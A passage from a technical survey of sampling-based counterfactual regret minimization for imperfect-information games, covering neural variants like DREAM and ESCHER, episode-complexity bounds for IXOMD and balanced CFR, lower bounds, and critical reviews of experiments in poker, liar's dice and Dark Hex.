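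Xu and colleagues ran the broadest experiments in this line of work, testing seven algorithms on eight games with four random seeds and 10 million episodes each. The games were Kuhn and Leduc poker and two sizes each of Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship, the largest with almost a million histories. The new algorithms converged faster than DREAM and outcome-sampling Deep CFR in most games. In four games, Xu and colleagues also removed the baseline, the summing of advantages and the faster CFR rules one at a time, and each removal made the results worse. Some of the gap with DREAM may come from tuning, because they chose $\alpha$ and the averaging weights by searching for the lowest final exploitability, while DREAM ran with settings inherited from Deep CFR.

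The Flop Hold'em experiment increased the number of episodes to 100 million, and each program played 20,000 games against five simple rule-based players, some cautious and some aggressive. The table gives the average winnings per game, with a big blind of 100 chips.

| Algorithm | Chips per game |
|---|---|
| Outcome-sampling Deep CFR | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
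| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

These differences are large, and DREAM could not even beat players who follow a handful of fixed rules. But these results don't measure distance from equilibrium, because a strategy that wins a lot from five predictable opponents may still lose heavily to one who studies it. The extra network for predictions also did not improve the results here.

### A cautionary case

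*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) proposes remedies for problems in neural outcome sampling, including delayed copies of the networks, uniform exploration and training the sampling strategy to reduce variance. Its main claim is that the best combination depends on the size of the game, and that small games need fewer remedies than large ones.

The experiments cannot support this. They cover only Kuhn and Leduc poker, with one final number per configuration and no repeated runs or error bars. In Kuhn poker, a bare version finished with an exploitability of 0.156, the full set of remedies with 0.172, and the full set minus exploration with 0.0628. Nine further runs with other settings for the exploration rate, the update interval or the variance penalty all finished below 0.172. The simplest explanation is that the run with the full set was unlucky, and that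 chance variation is about as large as the effects under study. Another problem is that the best result came from dropping exploration, which the same work shows is necessary for estimates that are correct on average.

The Leduc numbers have similar problems. The abstract reports a 23.5 percent improvement over the bare version, but the results, 0.3703 and 0.2386, make it 36 percent. The program uses networks to choose its moves but still keeps its regrets in a table, so it would not scale to the games for which researchers introduced networks. For Kuhn poker, which has twelve information sets, the networks have 20 blocks of layers with 1,536 units each.

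## How many episodes are needed (2020–2023)

DREAM's regret bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of decisions in a game, and the newer neural methods have even less theoretical support. Other researchers used tables instead of networks and asked how many episodes two players must play, in the worst game of a given size, before their average strategies have an exploitability of at most $\kappa$ with high probability. This question has a definite answer. Player 1 has $X$ information sets with $A$ actions at each, and player 2 has $Y$ information sets with $B$ actions at each. Both learn under bandit feedback, so each sees only its own observations, moves and payoffs.

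If each player's total regret after $T$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, exploitability is at most $2C/\sqrt{T}$, so $4C^2/\kappa^2$ episodes are enough to bring it down to $\kappa$. In the 2009 bound for outcome sampling, $C$ contains the factor $1/\delta$, which can grow exponentially with $d$, the largest number of decisions the player can face in a game. Papers on this problem usually omit constants and logarithmic factors from their rates and scale payoffs to between 0 and 1.

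### Separating learning from sampling

The 2009 proof handles regret matching and sampling together. In 2020, *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* pulled them apart. Take any rule that keeps regret low when it gets exact payoffs, and feed it unbiased estimates instead. Let $\tilde R_i^T$ be the average regret that the rule has on those estimates. Against any given alternative strategy, the true average regret then satisfies, with probability at least $1-p$,

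$$R_i^T \le \tilde R_i^T + (\Delta_i + M)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/p)}{T}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest difference between two strategies that a single estimate can give. The first term depends on the learning rule and the second on the sampling, so one can improve either without redoing the whole proof. Lanctot and colleagues had a factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$ where this bound has $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. If the accepted probability of failure $p$ is one in a million, the old factor is 1,000 and the new one is 3.7.

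For external sampling, $M$ is the range of payoffs. For outcome sampling, it is that range divided by the smallest probability with which the player samples any sequence of its own moves, which brings back the exponential factor. However, there is always a sampling strategy that gives every such sequence a probability of at least $1/(XA)$, where $XA$ is the total number of actions across the player's information sets. With this balanced strategy, $M$ is at most $XA$ times the payoff range. The sampling term alone would then take on the order of $(XA)^2/\kappa^2$ episodes to shrink below $\kappa$, which is large but polynomial in the size of the game. The analysis left $\tilde R_i^T$ open for this kind of sampling, so it did not yet establish how many episodes are needed in total.

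### Learning a model first

A learner can also use its episodes to learn the game's rules, as Zhou, Li and Zhu did in 2020 with posterior sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the games it might be playing, which differ in their chance probabilities and payoffs. It draws one game from this distribution, runs CFR on it as if it were the real one, plays, and updates the distribution with what it observes.

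Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, give the number of episodes as $SAB/\kappa^2$, where $S$ is the number of game states, including what each player cannot see. Because a state specifies both players' cards, $S$ can be much larger than $X$ or $Y$. The guarantee is also an average over games drawn from the learner's prior, so it does not hold if the prior is wrong. Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in a paper on learning games with hidden information from play alone, note that the learner must know the state space and its structure to write down a prior. They also give a different rate for the method, in which $S$ appears only as a separate term, so the exact number of episodes is uncertain.

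Zhang and Sandholm removed the need for the prior in 2021 by building confidence bounds around the estimated chance probabilities and planning optimistically within them. The two summaries differ here too. Bai and colleagues give $S^2AB/\kappa^2$, while the table by Kozuno and colleagues implies $(X^2A + Y^2B)/\kappa^2$.

### Playing against anyone

Outcome sampling can also play against a real opponent, but if it explores at every decision, its guaranteed average regret for a player with ten decisions falls only as $T^{-1/22}$. The algorithm in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) instead tries an action more often when more endings of the game can follow it. With high probability, its total regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so the average falls as $T^{-1/4}$ however long the game is. Halving the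 guaranteed regret takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with about four million times as many when exploring at every decision. The learner needs no description of its own decisions in advance, because it adds each information set to its table the first time it gets there. However, a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ requires a number of episodes proportional to $1/\kappa^4$, which is far worse than $1/\kappa^2$ at small $\kappa$.

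Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm (2021), in *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, got the better exponent with even less feedback. Their learner chooses a strategy and receives only the payoff, without seeing which path the game took. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but this bound holds only in expectation against each fixed strategy, which is too weak to guarantee an equilibrium in self-play.

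For example, a coin flip before the first round could decide which of two actions will win 1 in every round and which will lose 1. A player who always mixes the two equally has an expected regret of zero against either action, since each is equally likely to be the winning one. Yet in every run, the player ends with an average regret of 1 against the action that won. Exploitability depends on the regret against the best strategy in hindsight, which can be large even when the expected regret against each fixed strategy is zero.

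### Mirror descent and implicit exploration

Kozuno and colleagues obtained $\sqrt{T}$ regret with high probability, using an algorithm called IXOMD (implicit exploration online mirror descent). After each episode, mirror descent picks the strategy that does best on the latest estimated losses while staying close to the current strategy. A loss here is 1 minus the payoff. For a single decision, with the usual measure of distance, the rule becomes

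$$\sigma^{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \sigma^t(a)\,e^{-\eta\,\hat\ell(a)},$$

where $\hat\ell(a)$ is the estimated loss and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the player reacts to it. This is nearly the same as Exp3.

In a game with several decisions, the distance between a new strategy $\sigma'$ and the current $\sigma$ adds up the changes at all the player's information sets:

$$D(\sigma' \,\|\, \sigma) = \sum_I \pi_i^{\sigma'}(I) \sum_a \sigma'(a \mid I)\,\log\frac{\sigma'(a \mid I)}{\sigma(a \mid I)}.$$

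The distance gives little weight to changes at information sets that the new strategy rarely visits. It also makes the update quick to compute, because the strategy changes only at the information sets on the episode's path. The program updates these from the last to the first.

Suppose that in a hand of Kuhn poker, player 1 passes with the King, player 2 bets and player 1 folds, with every choice at probability 1/2. On a scale from 0 (losing 2 chips) to 1 (winning 2), the payoff is 0.25 and the loss 0.75. Suppose also that the program assigns this loss to the fold. It divides the loss by the probability of player 1's own two moves, 1/4, plus a small constant of 0.05 (explained below), so the estimated loss is $0.75/0.30 = 2.5$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the probability of folding is multiplied by $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.389. The probabilities of folding and calling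 now add up to $0.389 + 0.5 = 0.889$, so after normalizing, player 1 folds with probability 0.44. At the first decision, the probability of passing is multiplied by the same total, 0.889. After normalizing there too, it falls from 0.5 to 0.47, a smaller drop than for the fold.

The constant is the "implicit exploration" in the name. The ordinary importance-weighted estimate divides the loss by the probability of the player's own moves up to and including the action. IXOMD divides by that probability plus a constant $\gamma$:

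$$\hat\ell(I,a) = \frac{\ell}{\pi_i^\sigma(Ia) + \gamma}$$

if the episode took action $a$ at $I$, and zero otherwise. No estimate can now exceed $1/\gamma$. Suppose an action always has a loss of 1 and the player takes it in one episode out of 1,000. The ordinary estimate is 1,000 when it happens, with a variance of 999. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the estimate is about 91 and the variance 8.3.

In exchange, the estimate is too low on average. When the true loss is 1, the mean estimate is 0.09 for the rare action and 0.98 for an action the player takes half the time, so the bias falls almost entirely on rare actions. It makes them look better than they are, so the player tries them more often than the evidence warrants, and the method doesn't need deliberate random moves. This works only because the algorithm uses losses. If it shrank estimated gains towards zero instead, rare actions would look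 worse and the player would abandon them.

The proof has to show that the bias adds little to the regret. The loss estimate for an action with reach probability $\pi$ leaves out a fraction $\gamma/(\pi+\gamma)$ of the loss, and the action affects the player's own results with weight $\pi$, so its contribution to the error is less than $\gamma$. Over $T$ episodes and $XA$ actions, the player therefore underestimates its own losses by at most $\gamma TXA$. Random sampling can also make an alternative strategy look worse than it is. With high probability, this error is at most about $1/\gamma$ per action and $X/\gamma$ for a whole strategy, up to logarithmic factors. Setting $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{TA}$ balances the two errors and gives regret of about $X\sqrt{AT}$.

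Two players who both run IXOMD therefore need on the order of

$$\frac{X^2A + Y^2B}{\kappa^2}$$

episodes. The regret bound holds against any opponent, and even if an adversary picks a new game for every episode. Each update takes time proportional to $dA$, so Kozuno's group had answered a question that both of Farina's 2021 papers left open.

### Balanced exploration

In work that first appeared in 2022, Bai and colleagues reduced $X^2$ to $X$. They started from the fact that a decision tree can be lopsided. Suppose a player has two actions at the first decision. One leads to a single information set, and the other leads to one of 99, depending on what the opponent and chance do. If the player chooses between the actions at random, they see the single information set in half the episodes and each of the other 99 in about one episode out of 200 on average.

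Balanced exploration chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets behind it, here 1/100 and 99/100. More precisely, there is a separate balanced strategy $\xi^k$ for each $k$ up to $d$, aimed at the player's $k$-th decision. At an earlier information set, $\xi^k$ gives action $a$ the probability

$$\xi^k(a \mid I) = \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-th decisions reachable after taking } a \text{ at } I}{\text{number of } k\text{-th decisions reachable from } I},$$

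and at the $k$-th decision itself it picks uniformly. In Kuhn poker, the first player only has a second decision after passing, so the strategy $\xi^2$ always passes first.

The useful property concerns the ratio between how often a strategy $\sigma$ tries to reach an information set and how often the exploring strategy does. These ratios are importance weights. In the lopsided tree, let the player choose the large side with probability $y$. Under balanced exploration, the ratio for the lone information set is $(1-y)/0.01$, and for each of the other 99 it is $y/0.99$. The sum is

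$$100(1-y) + 99 \times \frac{y}{0.99} = 100,$$

whatever $y$ is. Under uniform exploration the sum is $2(1-y) + 198y$.

| Player's strategy at the first decision | Sum under balanced exploration | Sum under uniform exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small side | 100 | 2 |
| Each side half the time | 100 | 100 |
| Always the large side | 100 | 198 |

The general lemma also counts the action at the $k$-th decision. For every strategy $\sigma$,

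$$\sum_{I \text{ at decision } k}\;\sum_a \frac{\pi_i^\sigma(Ia)}{\pi_i^{\xi^k}(Ia)} = X_k A,$$

where $X_k$ is the number of information sets at the $k$-th decision. If the player has two actions at each of the 100 information sets, every sum in the table doubles, so the balanced one is 200, which is $X_kA$ as the lemma requires. The uniform one can reach 396. Bai and colleagues note that under uniform exploration the sum can be as large as $X_kA^k$, which is 400 here. With ten decisions and two actions at each, that limit is 512 times the balanced value.

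Balanced exploration can still require a large individual weight. In this tree, its largest weight is 200, on the smaller side of the tree, while uniform exploration never needs a weight above 4. The reason the sum matters more than the largest weight is in the regret analysis of Balanced CFR.

### Balanced CFR and balanced mirror descent

Balanced CFR is a form of outcome sampling. In each round a player plays $d$ episodes, one for each decision. In the $k$-th episode it follows $\xi^k$ up to and including the $k$-th decision, then plays its current strategy to the end, while the opponent plays its current strategy throughout. The program updates only the information set at the $k$-th decision. Because the player stops exploring afterwards, the later probabilities cancel out of the importance weight. This leaves a weight of $1/q_I$, which is at most $X_kA$, where $q_I$ is the probability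 that $\xi^k$ makes the moves up to and including the $k$-th decision.

At each information set the player uses Hedge, the exponential rule above without the constant $\gamma$, with a learning rate of $\eta\,q_I$. The standard bound for Hedge then makes the total regret at $I$ on the order of

$$\frac{\log A}{\eta\,q_I} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I).$$

The second term normally contains the average square of the estimates, which is up to $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)/q_I$, and the learning rate cancels the $q_I$. To get the overall regret, multiply by the best alternative strategy's own probability of going to $I$ and add up over the $k$-th decisions. The products in the second term are then the probabilities of actually arriving at each $I$. They add up to at most 1 per round, which leaves $\eta T/2$. In the first term, the sum is exactly the one in the lemma, so it comes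 to $X_kA\log A/\eta$. The best $\eta$ gives a regret of

$$\sqrt{2\,X_k A\,T\log A}.$$

With uniform exploration the sum would depend on which alternative turned out best, and the guarantee would have to allow for the worst case.

Balanced CFR needs on the order of $d^4(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ episodes. With regret matching, which most CFR programs use instead of Hedge, $A$ and $B$ become $A^2$ and $B^2$. As in all Monte Carlo CFR, the bound applies to the strategies the program is learning. The exploring strategies it actually plays may earn much less, so the method is suited to self-play and not to facing a real opponent.

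Balanced mirror descent, the version for real play, modifies IXOMD by replacing the constant $\gamma$ with $\gamma\,\pi_i^{\xi^k}(Ia)$ and weighting the distance between strategies in a similar way. The balanced strategy $\xi^k$ appears only in the formulas, and the player never follows it. With the new constant, the player underestimates its losses by at most $\gamma$ per decision in each episode, so by $\gamma d T$ in total, compared with $\gamma TXA$ before. The allowance for bad luck becomes about $XA/\gamma$. The product of the two is smaller by a factor of about $X$, and the total regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d^3XAT}$. Two such players need $d^3(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ episodes.

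This saving reduces the number of episodes only in larger games. With the constants from the two proofs, IXOMD guarantees the first player in Kuhn poker an average regret of at most 0.01 chips after about 440 million episodes, with at least 95 percent probability. Balanced mirror descent needs 5.5 billion episodes for the same guarantee, because its larger constants and higher power of $d$ outweigh the saved factor of six, the player's number of information sets. Both numbers are below the 25 billion that the 2009 bound required for outcome sampling.

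### The lower bound

No algorithm can do much better in general. Bai and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a game in which it needs at least a constant times $(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ episodes. In their hard game, one sequence of moves is slightly better than all the others, and the player can only find it by trying the sequences.

They also mention a simpler construction that gives the same result. The player is dealt one of $X$ cards and chooses among $A$ actions, and the payoffs for each card are unrelated to those for the others. Detecting an advantage of size $\kappa$ in a random payoff takes about $1/\kappa^2$ tries. The player has to do this for each of the $XA$ combinations of card and action, and each episode tests only one.

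*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) sharpened the bound by a factor of $d$ for games where the number of actions varies. In its hard game, the player chooses among $K$ actions once and then receives the same random payoff $d$ times, with no further choices. The total payoff is $d$ times larger than in a one-decision problem, so the regret is about $d\sqrt{KT}$. Counting the forced actions, the total number of actions, written $XA$ here, is about $Kd$, so the regret is about $\sqrt{d\,XA\,T}$. If every information set has the same number of actions, this game is ruled out and the extra factor disappears.

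The number of episodes needed still usually grows exponentially with the length of the game, because $X$ does. Limit hold'em has more than $10^{14}$ information sets. With at least two actions at each and $\kappa$ at 1 percent of the payoff scale, the formula $(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ gives at least $2 \times 10^{18}$ episodes, which would take more than 60,000 years at a million episodes per second. But the lower bound comes from games in which what a player learns at one information set is useless at any other. Poker has similarities between information sets that those games lack, and neural networks rely on them. The theory for tables therefore does not establish how many episodes a network needs.

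### What the learner must know

To compute balanced strategies, the player must know which information sets can follow which actions in its own decision tree, but not the chance probabilities, the payoffs or anything about the opponent's strategy. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because one traversal of the tree is enough to extract this structure. That is fair for a moderately sized game with written rules, but a learner that can only play episodes cannot make the traversal, and in limit hold'em the traversal would visit $10^{14}$ information sets. IXOMD needs only the actions available at the information sets it encounters and, for tuning, rough limits on the number of actions and decisions.

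Fiegel and colleagues wanted to match the rate of the balanced algorithms while requiring as little knowledge of the game as IXOMD. They replaced mirror descent with a related method, follow the regularized leader (FTRL), which recomputes the strategy from the sum of all estimated losses so far plus a penalty that keeps the strategy from becoming too extreme. Their first algorithm, Balanced FTRL, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors but still uses the shape of the tree.

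Their second algorithm, Adaptive FTRL, estimates what it needs from play. Whenever an episode takes action $a$ at $I$, the program adds

$$\frac{1}{\pi_i^\sigma(Ia) + \gamma(I,a)}$$

to a running total for that action, where $\gamma(I,a)$ is again a small constant for implicit exploration. The total estimates how many times the opponent and chance would have led to $I$ if the player had always tried to go there. Where the total is large, the program lowers both the learning rate and $\gamma(I,a)$.

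In the lopsided tree, after 1,000 episodes, the total for the lone information set is about 1,000. If chance picks evenly among the other 99, each of them has a total of about 10. The learning rates then differ by a factor of about 99, as in Balanced CFR, but without any counting in advance. If the opponent always leads to the same one of the 99, the program ends up treating that one like the lone information set. Adaptive FTRL's rate is worse than the optimal rate by one factor of $d$ and some logarithms.

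| Algorithm | Episodes needed, up to constants and logarithms | Needs the shape of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Farina and Sandholm | polynomial in $X, Y, A, B$, divided by $\kappa^4$ | no |
| IXOMD | $d^2(X^2A+Y^2B)/\kappa^2$ | no |
| Balanced CFR | $d^4(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ | yes |
| Balanced mirror descent | $d^3(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ | yes |
| Balanced FTRL | $d(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | $d^2(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ | no |
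| Lower bound, varying numbers of actions | $d(XA+YB)/\kappa^2$ | |

### Do the better rates show up in play?

Experiments have so far hardly shown the differences between these bounds. Fiegel and colleagues ran IXOMD, balanced mirror descent and their own two algorithms on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, where each player has 12, 1,092 and 24,570 actions in total. With the learning rates that the proofs prescribe, the algorithms did barely better than the theoretical bounds, so they tuned the rates separately for each algorithm and game. After tuning, all the algorithms performed about the same. Adaptive FTRL was a little worse than the rest, and a modified version without tight guarantees was slightly better on average. In liar's dice $X$ is in the thousands, but the factor of $X$ that separates the bounds for IXOMD and balanced mirror descent did not appear in the results. Perhaps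 these games are far from the worst case. Tuning also hides differences, because it gives each algorithm the best settings in hindsight.

None of these runs included outcome sampling with regret matching, so they do not show whether the newer algorithms improve on the method they were meant to replace. The nearest comparison is in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, which ran Monte Carlo CFR, mirror descent and FTRL with balanced outcome sampling, averaging 100 episodes per update. Monte Carlo CFR was clearly better in Goofspiel and in a pursuit game on a graph. In Battleship the three performed about equally by the end, and in a 13-rank version of Leduc poker FTRL overtook Monte Carlo CFR late in the run. Monte Carlo CFR had no learning rate to tune, whereas the other two used the best of four learning rates. The paper did not test the usual exploration rate of 0.6,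 so it does not measure the benefit of balancing either.

Farina and Sandholm report that their algorithm for unknown games significantly outperformed earlier ones, which had no guarantees. Bai and colleagues left experiments to future work.

Except for the two methods that learn a model, all the algorithms here with a $1/\kappa^2$ guarantee divide by the probability of the player's own moves, some after adding a constant to it. Fiegel and colleagues expect the resulting variance to cause problems in large games, especially when training a neural network on the estimates, and they name learning without importance sampling as an open problem.

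## Estimating regret without importance weights (2022)

Outcome sampling and most methods based on it multiply payoffs by importance weights, and baselines or balanced exploration only limit the harm when the weights grow large. *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm of the same name that learns from single episodes and estimates regret without importance weights. It needs a fixed sampling strategy and a function that gives the value of any history.

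### The two parts of the weight

When the opponent plays its current strategy during sampling, outcome sampling estimates the counterfactual value of an information set $I$ as

$$\tilde v_i(\sigma, I) = \frac{1}{\pi_i^\xi(z[I])}\cdot\frac{\pi_i^\sigma(z[I], z)}{\pi_i^\xi(z[I], z)}\;u_i(z).$$

The factor $1/\pi_i^\xi(z[I])$, the arrival weight, makes up for the episodes in which the player's own sampled moves did not lead to $z[I]$. The ratio after it, the continuation weight, corrects for sampling the player's later moves from $\xi$ instead of $\sigma$. The continuation weight times the payoff is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the value of the history $z[I]$ under the current strategies.

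ESCHER puts the value itself in place of this estimate. Let $u_i^\sigma(h,a)$ be the expected payoff if the player takes action $a$ at history $h$ and both players follow $\sigma$ afterwards, and let $u_i^\sigma(h)$ be the average of these values under the current strategy. If the episode passes through $h$ in $I$, the sampled regret is

$$\hat r(I,a) = u_i^\sigma(h,a) - u_i^\sigma(h),$$

and if the episode misses $I$, it is zero. The payoff at the end of the episode does not appear. DREAM uses the same kind of value function only as a baseline, which the sampled payoff then corrects.

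To remove the arrival weight, the player whose regrets the program is updating always draws its moves from a fixed strategy $\xi_i$, for example one that picks every action with equal probability. The opponent plays its current strategy, as before.

### Why the arrival weight can go

By perfect recall, player $i$ made the same moves on the way to every history in $I$. The probability $\pi_i^\xi(h)$ is therefore the same for all of them. Call it $w(I)$. The average of the sampled regret over all episodes is

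$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(I,a)\big] = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_i^\xi(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,\big(u_i^\sigma(h,a) - u_i^\sigma(h)\big) = w(I)\sum_{h \in I}\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,\big(u_i^\sigma(h,a) - u_i^\sigma(h)\big).$$

The last sum is the true counterfactual regret $r(I,a)$, so the average update is $w(I)\,r(I,a)$. Since $\xi_i$ never changes, $w(I)$ is the same in every iteration, and the regret totals at $I$ are on average $w(I)$ times the true totals. Regret matching divides each positive total by the sum of the positive totals, so $w(I)$ cancels as long as it is above zero.

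A learning rule that depends on the scale of the regrets would not cancel the constant. With an exponential rule such as Hedge, halving every regret at an information set has the same effect as halving the learning rate there. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* that, for this reason, ESCHER's idea does not carry over directly to mirror descent.

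A decision in Kuhn poker shows the difference. Player 1 has the King, has passed, and must call or fold after Player 2 bets. Both players' current strategies and the sampling strategy choose each action with probability 1/2. Calling is worth 2 and folding −1, so the current strategy is worth 0.5 and calling is worth 1.5 more. Player 1 passes first in half of the sampled episodes, so the arrival weight is 2.

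| Method | Sampled regret for calling when an episode arrives | Average over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome sampling | +4 after a call, +2 after a fold | 0.25 |
| Outcome sampling with exact baselines | +3 | 0.25 |
| ESCHER with exact values | +1.5 | 0.125 |

One episode in twelve reaches $I$. Outcome sampling doubles the regret estimate of 1.5, so its average over all episodes equals the true regret of 0.25. ESCHER records 1.5 unchanged, so its average is the true regret multiplied by $w(I) = 1/2$. Regret matching calls with either estimate.

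If player 1 instead explored around the current strategy, the probability of passing would change between iterations. Without arrival weights, some iterations would then count too much in the regret totals. DREAM solves this problem by weighting its training samples.

The variance of the estimate in this example falls from 0.69 with exact baselines to 0.17 with ESCHER, but only because every number is half as large. Given the same episodes, the two methods would produce identical strategies. Once the sampling strategy is fixed, a program that keeps its regrets in a table gains nothing from leaving out the arrival weight. Any gain would be for neural networks, which must fit the regrets of all information sets at once and do badly when those regrets differ by orders of magnitude.

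With a network, the constant cancels even sooner. ESCHER stores the sampled regrets of all iterations in one memory and learns their average, as Deep CFR does. The sum of the regrets at $I$ and the number of samples there both contain the factor $w(I)$, so it drops out of the average. Xu and colleagues prove that fitting a separate network to each iteration's outcome-sampling regrets and adding up their outputs gives a different result, because each regret is then divided by that iteration's probability of reaching $I$. Fixing one player's sampling strategy would not solve this, because the opponent's contribution to that probability keeps changing.

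### The guarantee

McAleer and colleagues prove that with exact values, and with probability at least $1-p$, the average regret satisfies

$$R_i^T \le \frac{2\,\Delta_i\,|A_i|\,|\mathcal{I}_i|}{\min_I w(I)}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(|A_i||\mathcal{I}_i|/p\big)}{T}}.$$

The sampled regrets never exceed the range of payoffs because no importance weights multiply them, so regret matching keeps their estimated totals small. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of zero-mean errors can drift, shows that these totals stay close to $w(I)$ times the true ones. The proof then divides by $w(I)$ to recover the true regret.

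The arrival weight no longer appears in the updates, but it does appear in the bound. With three actions, ten decisions and uniform sampling, $w(I)$ can be as small as $1/3^9$, or one in 19,683. The corresponding factor for outcome sampling with uniform moves is 59,049, so the theorem reduces the factor only by three times, and the factor still grows exponentially with the length of the game. An information set that random play almost never reaches gets almost no updates, however good those updates are.

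The balanced strategy from *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* would remove the exponential growth, because $1/\min w(I)$ would then be at most the player's total number of actions. McAleer and colleagues recommend this strategy on theoretical grounds, but in their experiments they sampled uniformly as an approximation, which is poor when the game tree is lopsided.

For the first player in Kuhn poker, the formula guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 chips after about four billion episodes, with a 5 percent risk of failure. The 2009 bound for outcome sampling needed 25 billion. The four billion excludes the work of computing exact values, which in general requires traversing the game tree below each history. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that the version with exact values is not practical.

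Values estimated by a network contain errors. If every sampled regret is off by at most $\nu$, McAleer and colleagues add a term of $|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\nu$ to the total regret over all iterations, so its contribution to the average would vanish as $T$ grows. This looks like a mistake, since the same error can recur in every iteration. The term belongs in the average regret, where it doesn't shrink with $T$. The actual effect may be much smaller than the term suggests, because an error matters only as often as play reaches the information set. Weighting errors this way limits the added average regret to at most $\nu$ times the number of decisions the player makes in one game. For ten decisions and errors of 0.01 chips, that is 0.1 chips.

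ESCHER, like ARMAC before it, therefore accepts a bias that more episodes cannot remove, where DREAM would only have noisier estimates.

### Learning the values

The practical version of ESCHER learns the value function along with the strategies. The steps below describe one iteration, using the settings from the experiments on medium-sized games.

1. The program plays 1,000 episodes in which both players follow their current strategies with a small admixture of random moves, about one percent. It trains the value network on the histories and the final payoffs.
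2. For each player in turn, it plays 1,000 further episodes. That player moves uniformly at random and the opponent follows its current strategy.
3. At each of the player's information sets on the path, the program asks the value network what every action is worth, subtracts the average under the current strategy, and stores the differences.
4. It trains a new regret network on everything stored so far, and regret matching turns the output into the next strategy.

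As in Deep CFR, another network learns the average strategy at the end, from a record of the moves played under the current strategies. This record needs no importance weights either. While one player moves at random, the other reaches each of its information sets with a frequency proportional to its own reach probability, because the random and chance moves have the same probabilities in every iteration.

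The value network learns mostly from histories that the current strategies produce, but the program then uses it to evaluate histories that random play produces. With three actions, a move that the current strategy never makes appears in the value network's training episodes about once in 300 opportunities, and two such moves in a row appear about once in 90,000. The network can be badly wrong about histories that are rare in its training data, and ESCHER turns these errors into bias.

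### How much lower the variance is

McAleer and colleagues measured variance in three board games where neither player sees the other's moves. The games were Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and two sizes of Dark Hex, with four and five cells to a side. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

They also ran two hybrids to find out which of the two changes to DREAM matters. One corrects a baseline with the sampled outcome, as DREAM does, but has no arrival weights. The other takes values directly from the network, as ESCHER does, but keeps the arrival weights.

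| Game | ESCHER | With corrected baselines | With arrival weights | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

(The 200,000 breaks the pattern and may be a misprint.)

Corrected baselines raise the variance because the program divides the value network's error by the probability of the sampled action, and does so again at every earlier move in the episode. In Leduc poker, where McAleer and colleagues could use tables and exact values, ESCHER had a variance of 5.3, compared with 280 for DREAM, 330 for the hybrid with arrival weights and 2,200 for plain outcome sampling. The hybrid and DREAM are nearly equal, as expected, because an exact baseline needs no correction. The whole remaining gap to ESCHER comes from the arrival weights.

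These ratios are enormous, but they exaggerate ESCHER's advantage. McAleer and colleagues took the variance over all the regret estimates from an iteration, pooled across information sets. It therefore includes differences in scale between information sets, and it falls whenever a method records smaller numbers, as in the example with the King. They also averaged it over only the first five iterations, when the strategies have had little time to develop, so it is weak evidence about the rest of training. Because DREAM applies the arrival weight to its training samples instead of its targets, the 46 million for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe probably describes numbers that its network never has to fit. The 41 may be closer to the noise in DREAM's targets, though the heavy sample weights can still disrupt training.

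In tests with tables on Leduc poker, Battleship and liar's dice, ESCHER with exact values had far lower variance than DREAM and outcome sampling, but its exploitability was about the same as theirs. McAleer and colleagues accept that variance matters little when the program uses tables. Their case for reducing it rests on the conjecture that high variance makes neural networks unstable.

### Results in large games

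They tested this conjecture by letting the trained programs play each other. ESCHER was about as strong as DREAM and neural fictitious self-play in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and it beat both in 5×5 Dark Hex. In dark chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can move to, it won more than 90 percent of its games against each. The two hybrids also did worse than ESCHER in the large games, which is the most useful result because they differ from ESCHER only in the features under test.

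ESCHER's wins in dark chess are weak evidence of skill, because its opponents there played no better than a program that moves at random. The networks received only the player's current view of the board, with no record of earlier views, and McAleer and colleagues say that none of the programs could be expected to play well. DREAM also got only an eighth of the training steps it had in the other games, because it would otherwise have run out of memory.

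Matches also don't measure distance from equilibrium, but these games were too large for McAleer and colleagues to compute exploitability.

### Costs and later work

ESCHER needs access to the hidden state because its value network takes both players' private information as input. It does not need a perfect simulator, because the network evaluates the actions that the episode did not take. The program has to play separate episodes to train the value network, though McAleer and colleagues suggest reusing the data from the regret updates instead. As in Deep CFR and DREAM, ESCHER's memory has to represent all past iterations, which becomes a problem when training produces far more samples than the memory can hold.

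They also left open how to choose a better fixed strategy. One of their suggestions is to sample from the average strategy. More episodes would then reach the positions that good players reach, but the average strategy changes during training, so $w(I)$ would no longer be constant and the proof would not apply.
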